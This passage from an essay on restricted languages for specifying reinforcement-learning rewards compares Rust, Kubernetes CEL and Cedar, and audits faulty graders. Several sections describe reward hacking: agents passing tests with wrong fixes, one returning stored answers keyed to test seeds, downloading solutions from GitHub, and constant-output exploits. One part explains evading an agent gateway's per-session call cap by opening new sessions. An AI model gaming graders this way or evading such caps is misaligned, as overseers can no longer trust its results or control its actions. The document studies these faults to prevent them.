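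One fault is very little to base a rate on. If faults occur independently, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of one goes up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A bigger concern is that people have had much longer to find faults in the older code, so the comparison favours Rust. But the Rust code would need a great many undiscovered faults to close a gap this large.

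Even the unsafe code compares well with C and C++. It makes up 4 percent of the 5 million lines, or 200,000 lines, so a single fault in it gives a rate of 5 per million lines, 200 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Vander Stoep suggests three likely reasons: most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, wrapping the code makes it easier to reason about, and reviewers read it more carefully.

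In 2025, memory faults fell below 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. This figure covers the whole platform, including Java and Kotlin code, so the drop can't be credited to Rust alone. Vander Stoep also rejects a ban on unsafe code as unworkable, because an operating system has to control hardware and call code in other languages.

### Who reads the unsafe code

As Rust Secure Code explains, cargo-geiger helps developers track unsafe code in the packages they depend on, and cargo vet records which packages someone has audited. Teams can import audits from organisations they trust, so they don't all have to audit the same package.

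Most developers don't take advantage of this. Only 6 percent of McCormack and colleagues' respondents checked their dependencies' unsafe code most of the time or always, and 88 percent did so sometimes or never. About half had used an automated auditing tool, but only 7 percent of those, roughly six people, had used cargo vet.

Some large projects require review of unsafe code. Chromium's *unsafe Rust Guidelines* require a member of a designated expert group to approve all unsafe code in the browser. The author adds an open comment to each new or changed unsafe block, and every outside package needs a recorded audit. Fuchsia, Google's operating system, lets any trusted developer certify that a package is safe to run. If the package contains unsafe code, only designated reviewers may rate the risk from that code.

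The value of an approval depends on how thorough the check was. Chromium estimates that a developer can skim 1,000 lines for obviously malicious code or home-made cryptography in under five minutes. A skim like that would be unlikely to catch the missing `if` in `first`. Even cargo vet's built-in standard for production software doesn't require a full review of a package's logic, according to Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria*.

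*Tock* (2026) describes an operating system for small devices that relies less on reviewers. Outside contributors mostly write kernel extensions, and the compiler rejects any unsafe code in them. Only the core and a few other parts may use `unsafe`. The kernel grew a great deal over ten years, while the amount of unsafe code stayed about the same. This took continuous maintenance. Where `unsafe` was allowed, developers kept finding new uses for it that were hard to remove later. Tock's developers now wish they had provided more ready-made safe wrappers.

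### Bugs behind safe interfaces

Wrapping works only if the wrapper enforces every rule that the code underneath relies on. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had AI agents look for unenforced rules in 16 widely used crates, most of which wrap C or C++ libraries. The agents found 225 bugs that could cause undefined behaviour, where a program breaks one of the compiler's assumptions and could then do anything. Programs with no unsafe code triggered all but 23 of these bugs.

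For example, one function in the `ssh2` crate returns text stored by a C library. The next call to the same function frees the memory holding that text, but the Rust compiler doesn't detect this and lets the program keep using the text.

These crates are probably among the hardest to wrap, because the rules often appear only in the C library's documentation or source code. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) covers a broader range. Its tool scanned over 100,000 crates, and manual checks of a random sample of about 10,000 confirmed 114 bugs in 83 crates, less than 1 percent of the sample. The tool probably missed other bugs.

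The results don't contradict Android's record. Most of the bugs that Momeu and Sen found appear only if a program misuses the crate in a particular way, which few programmers would do by accident. Even so, maintainers have fixed 26 of the 83 findings reported so far and rejected none.

The median audit cost $44, which may matter more for reward languages than the bugs do. At that price, agents could read the unsafe code that 88 percent of surveyed developers rarely check, but they would need instructions. In Momeu and Sen's controlled tests, agents looked for memory bugs and wrong behaviour without prompting but hardly ever reported incomplete safety documentation, even when asked.

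### Python detectors under the same rules

Marking worked in Lean and Rust when exceptions were few, when software listed them automatically, when someone who could refuse them did the review, and when a safe interface enclosed them. A reward machine with Python detectors could try to meet the same conditions. The entry for the coffee detector might look like this in a hypothetical reward language:

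```
event coffee
    code      detectors/coffee.py, fingerprint 9f2c41
    reads     camera image
    returns   true or false
    approved  2 December, by a reviewer on another team
```

Keeping exceptions few should be easy in robot simulators, where a handful of detectors for distance, contact and position could serve many tasks. Tock's experience suggests supplying these detectors from the start, before each team writes its own. It is much harder in language-model training, where each of Prime Intellect's roughly 198,000 software tasks would add its own set of tests as an exception. Skimming each set for five minutes would take 16,500 hours, about eight years of full-time work. AI audits at $44 each would cost $8.7 million, though a set of tests should cost less to audit than a whole crate. Marking these exceptions can show where the general-purpose code is, but it can't keep the amount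 small.

Lean's `#print axioms` command traces all of a theorem's dependencies to find the axioms it uses, but nothing records what `get_events()` calls. A reward compiler could automatically trace events the way Lean traces axioms. If the coffee reward depended on the coffee and office events, the compiler would add "depends on: coffee, office". The fingerprint would have to cover imported libraries and the weights of any image classifier, because changing either can change the reward. Python can load code while it runs, so the detector would also need a sandbox that blocks everything not on the list.

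The software that starts a training run could refuse to start if any detector's fingerprint is missing from a list of approved detectors. As in Chromium, someone other than the author should give the approval. Teams could share approvals for common detectors through a tool like cargo vet. A team that runs its own training software could still delete the check.

The language can give detectors a safe interface, which ensures that a detector returns only true or false, finishes in time, and can't change the machine's state or the score. The machine's largest possible reward and the result of the loop search then stay the same whatever the detector returns. But no interface can guarantee that the picture really contains coffee when the detector returns true. Android's figures are about memory faults, which correspond to a detector that breaks out of its wrapper. They don't show that marking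 would reduce the number of detectors that give wrong answers, a problem more like a mistranslated theorem.

A reward wrapper also has to withstand more than a Rust wrapper does. A bug that only an odd sequence of calls can trigger may sit harmlessly in a Rust crate for years. An agent in training tries millions of odd sequences, and if one fools the coffee detector, the reward reinforces it. Reviewers would therefore have to assume that the agent will find such faults, as Lean's users now do with AI-generated proofs, and test each detector against an agent trained to fool it.

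## Kubernetes expressions and Cedar: limits set in advance

Marked exceptions help only if someone reads them, whereas a program enforces an expressiveness budget by rejecting any specification over the limit before it takes effect. Two policy languages in production use such budgets. Kubernetes, a system for running software on a cluster of computers, uses the Common Expression Language (CEL) to decide which changes to the cluster to accept. Applications use Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), to decide who may do what.

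CEL's budget limits how long a rule can take to run, while Cedar's limits which constructs a policy can contain.

### Pricing a rule before accepting it

Kubernetes users can add their own kinds of object, such as a database or a firewall, by uploading a resource definition. The definition lists the object's fields and can include CEL rules that every such object must meet. For example, a rule might require that the minimum number of copies of a program not exceed the maximum. CEL has no general loops, but a rule can test every item in a list.

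The server that accepts changes also runs these rules, so one slow rule could hold up the whole cluster. Kubernetes therefore measures the work each rule does in cost units, which don't depend on the hardware. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a comparison counts as 1 unit and writing out a list counts as at least 40. Searching a text for a pattern uses roughly as many units as the length of the pattern times the length of the text.

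When someone uploads a definition, the server estimates how much computation each rule would need on the largest object the definition allows. According to Google's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023), this is possible for any CEL expression because the language is deliberately less expressive than a general-purpose one. The server rejects the definition if the estimate for any single rule exceeds one limit, or if the total for all its rules exceeds another.

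Kubernetes also counts units while a rule runs. It stops a rule at 1 million units, which takes roughly 0.1 seconds, and limits all the rules on one object to a combined 10 million, according to pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024). Unlike the estimate, these limits catch a slow rule only when somebody submits a large object.

### Two lists without a maximum length

Suppose a firewall object has a list of open ports and a list of blocked ports, and no port may appear on both. The rule below compares every open port with every blocked one:

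```yaml
properties:
  open:
    type: array
    items: {type: integer}
  blocked:
    type: array
    items: {type: integer}
x-kubernetes-validations:
- rule: "self.open.all(p, !self.blocked.exists(q, p == q))"
```

The definition doesn't limit the length of the lists, so the estimate has to allow for very long ones. If each list could hold a million entries, the worst case would be a million times a million comparisons, or 10¹² units. At 0.1 seconds per million units, that is 100,000 seconds, more than a day. The server rejects the definition, even if no real firewall would list more than 20 ports.

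The author can fix this by adding `maxItems: 100` to each list. The worst case is then 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons, which take about a millisecond. Even if we allow ten units per comparison to cover the other work in the loop, the rule would use only 100,000 units.

Kubernetes (2022) notes that the limit is high, and that exceeding it usually takes a rule like this one, whose computation grows at least with the square of the size of an unbounded input. It also recommends declaring a maximum size for every list, map and text. But with a maximum of 100, the server will reject a firewall with 101 open ports.

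Some rule writers find the rejections hard to understand. Speed (2024), an engineer at Red Hat, gave a conference talk about relatively simple rules that Kubernetes rejects for being more than 100 times over budget. Red Hat also describes a bug that made the estimate ignore the maximum length declared for fields holding either a number or text. Until developers fixed the bug, a rule writer could declare a maximum length, as advised, and still have the rule rejected.

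### Webhooks remain available

A cluster can also send each change to a webhook, a separate server that approves or rejects the change using whatever code its owner likes. This was the usual way to write complicated checks before CEL. Kubernetes' *KEP-2876*, the proposal to add CEL to resource definitions, argues that webhooks make the definitions much harder to develop and operate. The proposal aims to let authors handle far more checks without webhooks.

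CEL therefore appeals to authors mainly because they don't have to run another server, a practical benefit like the speed of restricted Python in robot simulators.

No one seems to have published a count of how many checks have moved from webhooks to CEL, and the indirect evidence is thin. KodeKloud's *CEL Expressions Part 1* shows that Kyverno, a separate tool for enforcing policies on clusters, accepts CEL rules. Kubernetes has also kept adding functions for common needs, including handling IP addresses in version 1.31 and software version numbers in version 1.34. These additions show that a restricted language can grow without giving up its budget. They also give some users less reason to run a webhook, but they don't show that those users have stopped.

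Limiting how much compute a rule can use does little to help people work out what it means, though. The hash-based grader for OpenAI's sandbox, for example, took little compute to run but was impractical to analyse. To let people analyse what rules mean, a language has to restrict what can be written as well as how long the rules run.

### What Cedar's solver can answer

A Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal (such as a user) to take an action on a resource, sometimes under conditions. Cedar denies a request if no policy permits it or if any policy forbids it.

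*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. To compare two versions of a set of policies, the compiler produces a formula that is true when one version allows a request and the other doesn't. If the solver finds such a request, it is a genuine counterexample to the claim that the versions are equivalent. If the solver proves there is none, the versions agree on every possible request.

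AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a shop that allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited editions. Someone changes the exception to cover only orders that both include limited editions and have more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. Cedar's analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

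The solver can handle such questions because Cedar leaves out features such as unbounded loops. For example, users can belong to teams, and teams to larger teams, but no team can contain itself, even indirectly. Without this rule in the formula, the solver might report an impossible counterexample in which two teams contain each other. Stating the rule for every possible team would make the problem undecidable, but a Cedar policy can refer to only a limited number of users and teams, so the compiler states the rule for just those. This method would fail if a policy could loop over any number of teams.

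Cutler and colleagues tested the analysis on three example applications, where translating the policies and solving the formulas took 75 milliseconds on average. In their timings of ordinary decisions, Cedar was 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, a more expressive policy language. Cedar's designers ran these comparisons themselves, and they used OpenFGA's in-memory storage, which is meant mainly for debugging. A Rego user could also narrow the gap by working out team memberships in the application beforehand, though this moves part of the logic out of the policy.

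The designers modelled Cedar in Lean and proved, among other things, that a policy forbidding a request always overrides any that permit it, and that Cedar allows a request only if some policy permits it. Writing the proofs revealed several bugs. Random tests, including comparisons between the Lean model and the real software, revealed nearly two dozen. In 2024 the proof that the solver's formulas match Cedar's behaviour was still a pen-and-paper one, and a Lean version was under way.

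### Features that Cedar's designers turned down

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives the reasons for excluding loops and changes to stored data. The other reasons in the table come from published proposals that Cedar's designers accepted, and from *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023), which they later rejected.

| Feature | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
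| Loops | They would make it hard to limit how long a decision takes |
| Changes to stored data | Without them, policies can run in parallel and in any order |
| Testing every member of a set | The solver couldn't analyse it |
| A function that returns the current time | Its result changes between calls, so the solver can't model it |
| Time zones | They are complicated and change often |
| Converting timestamps to calendar dates | It would probably need loops whose length depends on the input |

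The proposal to add set operators shows how seriously Cedar's designers take analysis. With these operators, a policy could allow access only if every port number in a request is at least 8000. The designers accepted the proposal in November 2023 and revised it to make it analyzable, but in May 2024 they found that the revised version still wasn't and rejected it. Allowing comparisons only with constants might have solved the problem, but they weren't sure the operators would still be useful enough. CEL has the same kind of operator and counts each item toward a limit, which only has to restrict running time.

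Anyone who wants to add an operator or built-in function to Cedar has to submit a written proposal. The designers want to be able to model every addition in Lean and to keep the solver's questions decidable. Accepted additions include a test for an object's type (released in December 2023), tags (October 2024), and dates and durations (January 2025, as an experimental feature).

Date support had been a popular request, but the complications of time zones and leap years delayed it. The designers eventually accepted a smaller version, which lets policies compare dates and measure the time between them but not determine the day of the week. It was released five months after it was proposed. In a 2024 discussion of another Cedar proposal, a contributor complained that anyone who needs a new data type has to get it into the official software, and that this process "does not scale."

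Before Cedar supported dates, its designers suggested that applications do the calculation and pass the policy a value such as `isWorkingHours`. They admit that this makes the policy's logic hard to audit, because part of it moves into the application's code. A policy that blocks access at weekends still needs the application to supply the day. Part of the logic therefore sits outside the restricted language, as it does with a reward machine's labelling function, and the solver can't detect a mistake there.

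Another accepted proposal lets each service limit the number of steps, or level, a policy can use to look up related objects, because these lookups take time. At level 1, a policy can use `principal.manager` but not `principal.manager.manager`. A service could, for example, refuse any policy above level 3. The proposal checks the policies of Cedar's published example applications and finds that three need level 1 and four need level 2. These are only examples, but it is sensible to check what people write before setting a limit.

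### Checking what AI agents do

Cedar policies now also control what AI agents can do with their tools. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a gateway that checks each tool call against Cedar policies and blocks any call they don't allow. AWS previewed this feature in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and released it fully in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

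AWS chose Cedar over languages such as Python because general-purpose code is too difficult to analyse. Administrators can describe a rule in plain English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The analysis then checks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and its findings guide corrections. The service won't attach a set of policies with such errors to the gateway. Rewards could benefit from the same arrangement, since language models already write many of them and people wouldn't have to learn the restricted language.

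Customers can still run their own general-purpose code at the same gateway, before or after each tool call, as AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, but many rules for agents depend on what happened earlier, such as "get approval before selling shares". In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds such conditions to Cedar. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's interpreter checks the record of past events and passes the result to Cedar as an extra value. Cedar's formal analysis tools don't support policy sets that use these conditions, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language to let customers who don't need history keep the analysis. Every Cedar policy also works in Dogwood.

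Conditions about history are also easy to get wrong. Suppose a policy caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000, and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the policy adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has finished yet. Changing one word, from "completed" to "requested," makes the policy block the third.

AgentCore also sets limits on Dogwood. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, it allows at most 25 policies with such conditions per policy engine, three history operators in each, and a window of 24 hours. These limits keep the checks manageable but don't make the analysis possible again. The history also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier, so a caller can get around a cap of ten calls per session by starting a new session after every tenth call.

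### Why rewards are harder to limit

A budget can stop people only if they must pass a checkpoint they don't control. Kubernetes has one in the server that accepts changes, and AgentCore has one in its gateway, at least for tools that agents reach through it. Cedar alone doesn't provide a checkpoint, and in AgentCore the service does the refusing. Cedar's validator is optional, and policies that fail it can still run, according to the Cedar documentation.

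Someone who writes a reward usually also runs the training software and can delete the check that enforces a budget. Outside a hosted service like OpenAI's, the budget would therefore usually be only a warning. It could still catch mistakes, but it couldn't keep general-purpose code out.

Rewards are also harder to analyze than policies. Two policies either give the same decision on a request or they don't, but two rewards can differ slightly, and the size of the difference matters. An agent also adds up its rewards over time. Cedar's solver examines one request at a time, so it couldn't find a fault like the A-B loop.

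Dogwood shows how easily a language can become hard to analyse once it handles sequences, though some rules about sequences can still be analysed. "Approval before sale", for example, needs an automaton with only two states, as long as the rule ignores time limits and doesn't have to match the details of the sale to those of the approval. A reward language could therefore borrow declared bounds from CEL and strict rules about new features from Cedar, but it would need automata to analyse sequences.

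The last difference is how often people change what they write. Reward designers may revise a reward several times a day. An automatic check that took seconds wouldn't slow them down much, but they couldn't wait five months for a new operator in the middle of an experiment. A reward language would therefore need to have a large library and allow some outside code from the beginning.

### A budget for a reward language

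The following budget is hypothetical, and its numbers are rough guesses:

| Part of the reward | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| States in the compiled machine | 1,000 | Keep the loop search fast |
| Different events | 10 | Keep the loop search fast |
| Terms in any one sum | 20 | Let a person read them all |
| Arithmetic | Addition, fixed weights, minimum, maximum, absolute value | Let a solver compare two rewards |
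| Measured quantities | A declared range for each | Let a tool calculate the largest and smallest reward |
| External detectors | 5 | Leave few enough to review |

Ten events can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a machine with 1,000 states could have about a million edges. Karp's algorithm would then need about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. If an edge gives a weighted sum instead of a fixed number, the search would have to use the ends of the declared ranges and would raise more false alarms. The training software would have to keep every value within its declared range, or the results wouldn't hold.

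Declared bounds would make some counting possible. The rule "give reward only if the agent has seen A exactly as often as D" normally needs an unbounded counter. If the designer declares that the two counts never differ by more than 50, the counter needs only 101 values. As with `maxItems`, the designer has to accept what happens when the difference exceeds the bound, such as the episode ending.

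The A-B-C-D patrol, the coffee task and Bonsai's ball on a plate would all fit within this budget. The button-pressing reward, which has one state and three terms, would also fit if the language supplied distance as a built-in measurement. Most of the weighted sums in the driving papers would probably fit too, though nobody appears to have tested real rewards against a budget like this. A language designer should run such a test before setting the limits, as Cedar's designers did with levels.

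Several rewards from earlier examples would exceed it:

- **Running and walking robots.** The HalfCheetah reward squares the agent's actions, and the HumanoidBench rewards multiply several terms together. Both break the arithmetic limit. Allowing multiplication would let them in, at the price of slower comparisons between rewards.
- **Tasks with many conditions.** Four conditions with four states each compile to at most 4⁴ = 256 states, but a fifth can bring the total to 1,024. The designer would see the compiler reject the whole reward because of one short line, much as Kubernetes authors do.
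- **Collections of software tasks.** Each task has one external detector, its set of tests, so each reward fits. But a limit on the whole collection, like the Kubernetes limit on a whole definition, would exclude almost all of Prime Intellect's software tasks.

A reward that only returns a judge model's score would pass the budget, because it has one state, one term and one detector, even though all of its logic is outside the core. To prevent this, the budget could also limit how much of the score comes from detectors. But a 50 percent limit would reject `0.2 * format + 0.8 * code` if `code` runs tests. It would also reject almost any other reward that depends mainly on whether a program works, which is what people who train coding agents most need to measure.

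## Who would gain from a restricted reward language and who could require one

People who can use Python instead will accept an expressiveness budget only if they gain something from it or someone they depend on requires it. Every new programming language has to win users from older ones, and research on how languages spread suggests what a reward language would need to offer.

### What makes a language spread

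*Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) combines records of more than 200,000 open-source projects with several surveys of programmers. In one survey, 1,679 people, most of them professionals, rated how much each of 14 factors had influenced their choice of language for their latest project. Open-source libraries came first, with more than 60 percent giving them medium or strong weight. Existing code and various kinds of experience with the language took the next four places. Safety and correctness came tenth, and simplicity came last, at 25 percent.

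Respondents gave little weight to a language's design, even though they probably cared more about languages than the average programmer does. Most had followed a link from a site such as Slashdot to a set of charts comparing programming languages.

A restricted reward language would start behind Python on all five leading factors. Python has the libraries, thousands of environments already use it, and nearly everyone who trains agents knows it. The restricted language is simple and tools can analyse it, but programmers ranked advantages of that kind low. Its designers would therefore do better to spend their time on a large library of ready-made checks than on elegant syntax. They could also let people keep their existing code, for example by making the restricted reward one file inside an ordinary Python package.

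Two other findings are more encouraging. Correctness mattered more to people in organisations with over 100 employees, including the leading AI companies, although existing code also mattered more to these people. And a few specialised languages are extremely popular, such as SQL for querying databases and CSS for laying out web pages. Much of their success probably comes from working with software that people want anyway, databases and browsers. A reward language could benefit in the same way if a popular training service expected users to write their rewards in it.

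Meyerovich and Rabkin point out in *Socio-PLT* that programmers may also ignore benefits they can't see directly or soon. A proof that a reward has no profitable loop is easy to undervalue, because the user never sees the training run it saved. A warning that the A-B loop earns more than the full tour is much more persuasive, especially if it appears within seconds. Robotics researchers could see the benefit of restricted Python at once, because their training ran faster.

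### Where rewards go wrong

The number of runs an analysis would save depends on where the faults are. A tool that analyzes only the core will miss a faulty detector, an environment that leaks the answer, or a reward that correctly implements a mistaken intention.

The most detailed count comes from the training run behind *Avalon-M1*, which used 147 environments. Every one to three days, the team searched records of 10,000 to 100,000 attempts for signs of cheating or broken grading. The table sorts the faults they fixed by what a tool would have had to inspect to find them. It leaves out crashes, clashes between agents and badly ordered task lists. One environment can appear in several rows.

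| Fault | Environments | Where a tool would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat submission gets a new grade | 48 | The reward's own logic |
| An input that earns no grade ends the episode | 24 | The reward's own logic |
| Reward grows with tool calls, or losing play scores like winning play | 11 | The reward's own logic |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | The reward's logic and the mix of test cases |
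| Feedback reveals the answer or the hidden tests | 60 | The environment |
| The agent can recover the solution from files, history or the network | 14 | The environment |
| References are wrong or tasks impossible | 34 | The detectors |
| The grader blocks honest work or hides results | 23 | The detectors |
| A program built "from scratch" calls an existing tool | 15 | The detectors |
| A language-model grader fails or times out | 11 | The detectors |
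| A program contains a table of known answers | 2 | The detectors |

The first row is inflated because it counts every environment that adopted a shared fix, whether or not anyone had seen the fault there. Without that row, the reward's own logic accounts for 35 of 210 entries, or 17 percent. Adding the constant answers brings the share to 24 percent.

Reward machines handle these faults well. If each tool call adds to the reward, repeating pointless calls increases the total, and the loop search finds that loop. If a submission takes the machine to a terminal state, a second submission can't add any reward. But the team dealt with repeat submissions by changing one shared Python library, so a restricted language wasn't the only solution.

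The constant answers are a borderline case. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input got 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. A tool could have predicted the 75 percent figure only if it had been given the number of test cases that expected an error.

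In another environment, the reward formula was at fault. The agent had to write cryptographic software that accepts valid test cases and rejects invalid ones. For each group of cases, the reward multiplied the share of valid cases accepted by the share of invalid cases rejected. A program that accepts everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, as the author intended. But a program that accepts each case at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) on average, which is a quarter of the full score when p = 0.5. The team calculated that such a program would have scored about eight times as much as a partly working one.

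The standard fix is Youden's J, which adds the two shares and subtracts 1. The guesser then scores p + (1 − p) − 1 = 0 for any p. A tool that can analyze the formula could find the original fault and confirm the repair without training anything.

### When the tests are the reward

The core of the reward code for software tasks is usually a single line that gives 1 if the tests pass, so nearly everything that can go wrong is in the tests.

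In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests, then ran each one alongside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number rose to 28 or 29, depending on the run.

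The same fault occurs in training data. Rajan checked 873 attempts that had passed their tests and been used to train a public coding model. In 169 of them, the fix gave a different result from the correct one on a case that the task described. A language model judged 60 of these, or 6.9 percent of all the attempts, to be plainly wrong. One fix checked for the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. No person checked the judgements, but a second model agreed on 56 of the 60.

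Audits of benchmarks, the task collections that people use to compare models, support the same conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how the maintainers of a well-known set of 731 programming tasks fixed or removed 480 of them. Some tests contradicted the instructions, some required things the instructions never mentioned, and others did not check the whole change. According to Rajan, the work took engineers 404 hours, or about 33 minutes per task in the original set. Rajan then tried to pass 100 of the repaired tasks with wrong fixes and still succeeded on 23.

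*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) sorts benchmark faults into those in the instructions, the environment and the evaluation. It has no separate category for mistakes in combining scores, probably because most benchmarks score each answer only as pass or fail.

A good library could prevent some of these faults even if analysis couldn't. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 environments. One had a wrong expected value, and five others had an ambiguous output format, such as a test that required a particular spacing or key order that the agent hadn't been told about. A built-in comparison for structured data would prevent such format faults, as it would have for `1` and `1.0` in OpenAI's string checks.

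Audits are less useful for judging rewards whose designers wanted the wrong thing, because an audit usually compares a reward with its designer's intention. In one of Avalon-M1's chemistry environments, the agent had to work out which molecules react to form a given product. The grader scored the similarity between the proposed molecules and the true ones. Since a product resembles its ingredients, an agent that returned the product itself got 0.67, while wrong answers from genuine attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. The code measured similarity correctly, but similarity was the wrong thing to reward. The humanoid rewards that gave credit for flailing had the same weakness.

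The objection that most faults lie outside the core is therefore largely right, especially for software tasks, where analyzing the core would have caught none of the wrong fixes that Rajan found.

### Why a small core can still help

Defenders of restricted languages can reply that separating the core from everything else makes the rest easier to review. For example, *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward machine for the task's logic and a vision-language model to detect events in camera images. In one task, a simulated robot had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. It succeeded 53 percent of the time with the model's event labels and 97 percent with correct labels. The reward machine was the same in both tests, so the labels must have caused the difference. This would have been much harder to establish if a single Python function had mixed vision and scoring.

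Avalon-M1's developers also made checking easier by restricting a language, although they restricted the agent's programs, not the rewards. In some environments, the agent must build software from scratch in Rust. To check that the result doesn't secretly run an existing program, the grader searches for the standard functions that start other programs. Unsafe Rust could start one without calling those functions, so the compiler is set to reject all unsafe code. OCaml, another language in these environments, has no such setting, so the team had to write its own checks of the source and build files.

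But separation makes little difference for software tasks, because each task comes with its own tests. Moving one line of scoring into a restricted language saves almost none of the 33 minutes.

A restricted reward also can't stop an agent from finding another way to cheat. After Avalon-M1's developers removed later versions of the code from one environment's history, 24 of 66 attempts in one audit downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those attempts averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

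### A break-even calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that writing a reward in a restricted language takes an extra $600 of somebody's time and lowers the chance of wasting a training run by 5 percentage points. If a run costs C, the expected saving is 0.05 × C. The language pays for itself when

C > 600 / 0.05 = $12,000.

The threshold falls to $1,200 per run if the same reward serves ten runs, and it rises if the analysis catches fewer faults. If faulty rewards ruin 20 percent of runs and the analysis catches 17 percent of the faults, the chance of a wasted run falls by only 3.4 percentage points and the threshold is about $17,600. For a software task whose core is one line, the reduction in that chance is close to zero, so hardly any run is expensive enough to reach the threshold.

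A robotics researcher whose runs take five minutes on two consumer graphics cards is far below any of these thresholds. Training a large language model can cost far more than $12,000, but a fault in one environment rarely wastes the whole run. If a run costs $1 million and uses 147 environments equally, each environment's share is about $6,800.

That share may understate the damage. *Avalon-M1* cites 2025 research in which models that learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. A company worried about this has a reason to fund checks even if they cost more than the computing time they save is worth.

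The restricted language also has to compete with cheap tests of graders written in ordinary Python. Rajan's attacks and comparisons on the 49 software tasks cost $14.36 in model fees, or about 29 cents per task, plus a few hours of computing. Ray likewise recommends attacking graders before training. Avalon-M1's developers added tests to check that every trivial strategy, such as always failing or submitting nothing, scores about zero. When valuing a restricted language, a buyer should therefore count only the faults it would catch that such tests miss.

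### When a language model writes the reward

The cost of writing is the easiest part of this calculation to change. If a language model drafts the restricted reward and a person spends $30 worth of time reviewing it, the original threshold falls from $12,000 to $600.

When a prompt doesn't name a programming language, though, language models usually write Python. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks without naming a language. On standard benchmarks, the models used Python for 90 to 97 percent of the tasks. They then described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

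When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the top-ranked language was the one the model had used most in only 7 of 40 cases. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may pick more suitable languages.

This preference is only a default, and one line in a prompt can override it, as Eureka's prompt did when it required TorchScript. A harder question is how well models write in a notation that they have seldom seen. They have seen far less temporal logic than Python, and the results vary:

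- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a system that translated software requirements into temporal logic. Every formula was grammatically correct, and 88.4 percent had the right meaning.
- *LTLGuard* (2026) tested smaller models. The largest gains in accuracy tended to come from forcing the output to follow the grammar and adding relevant examples to the prompt.
- Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, did without text generation. Their classifier answers a fixed set of questions about an instruction, and the answers determine the formula. On three benchmarks it matched or beat the best language models that run locally, with as little as a tenth of the running time and energy.

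The classifier works because the logic has a small, fixed grammar. Nobody could write a similar list of questions covering every Python program, so here the restriction makes rewards easier to write automatically.

An accuracy of 88.4 percent is too low to trust without review. If a reward combines five translated conditions and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.884⁵, or about 54 percent. A compiler would accept the incorrect translations because they are grammatically correct.

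Reward machines seem easier, at least for short tasks. Parac, Ardon and colleagues had an open-weight model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each. The tasks resembled the A-B-C-D patrol and the coffee delivery. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine behaved exactly like an expert's. The other six machines were malformed, so a compiler could have rejected them. When the researchers supplied the list of events, the model got all 120 right.

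The training experiments used the experts' versions instead of these machines. Still, a perfect score when the events were given suggests that the remaining difficulty is mostly in choosing and detecting the events.

In *ARM-FM*, the model also writes the detectors, as Python functions. Several open models wrote machines and detectors for 1,000 small grid tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models got both parts right much more often. Mistral Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct detectors. A person can approve or correct each draft, but the system also works with unreviewed Python.

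Dividing a task into stages may help the language model as well. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) observes that methods such as Eureka generate a reward for the whole task at once, which is complicated and often requires human feedback or a long search. Its method first has the model split the task into short subtasks, much as a reward machine does.

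Language models remove much of the old objection that restricted languages are tedious to write and that nobody knows them. Python's familiarity also matters less, since the person no longer has to write the code. But language models also make Python rewards cheaper to write, and they can write attacks on those rewards for a few cents each.

### Buyers and hubs

AI laboratories that buy environments are the most likely to require a restricted reward language. A laboratory pays for the training run, so it loses money if a reward is faulty, whereas the supplier pays for writing the reward more carefully. The supplier has little reason to spend the extra $600 unless the contract requires it. Such a requirement would let the laboratory refuse environments that don't comply, much as Kubernetes can reject changes to a cluster.

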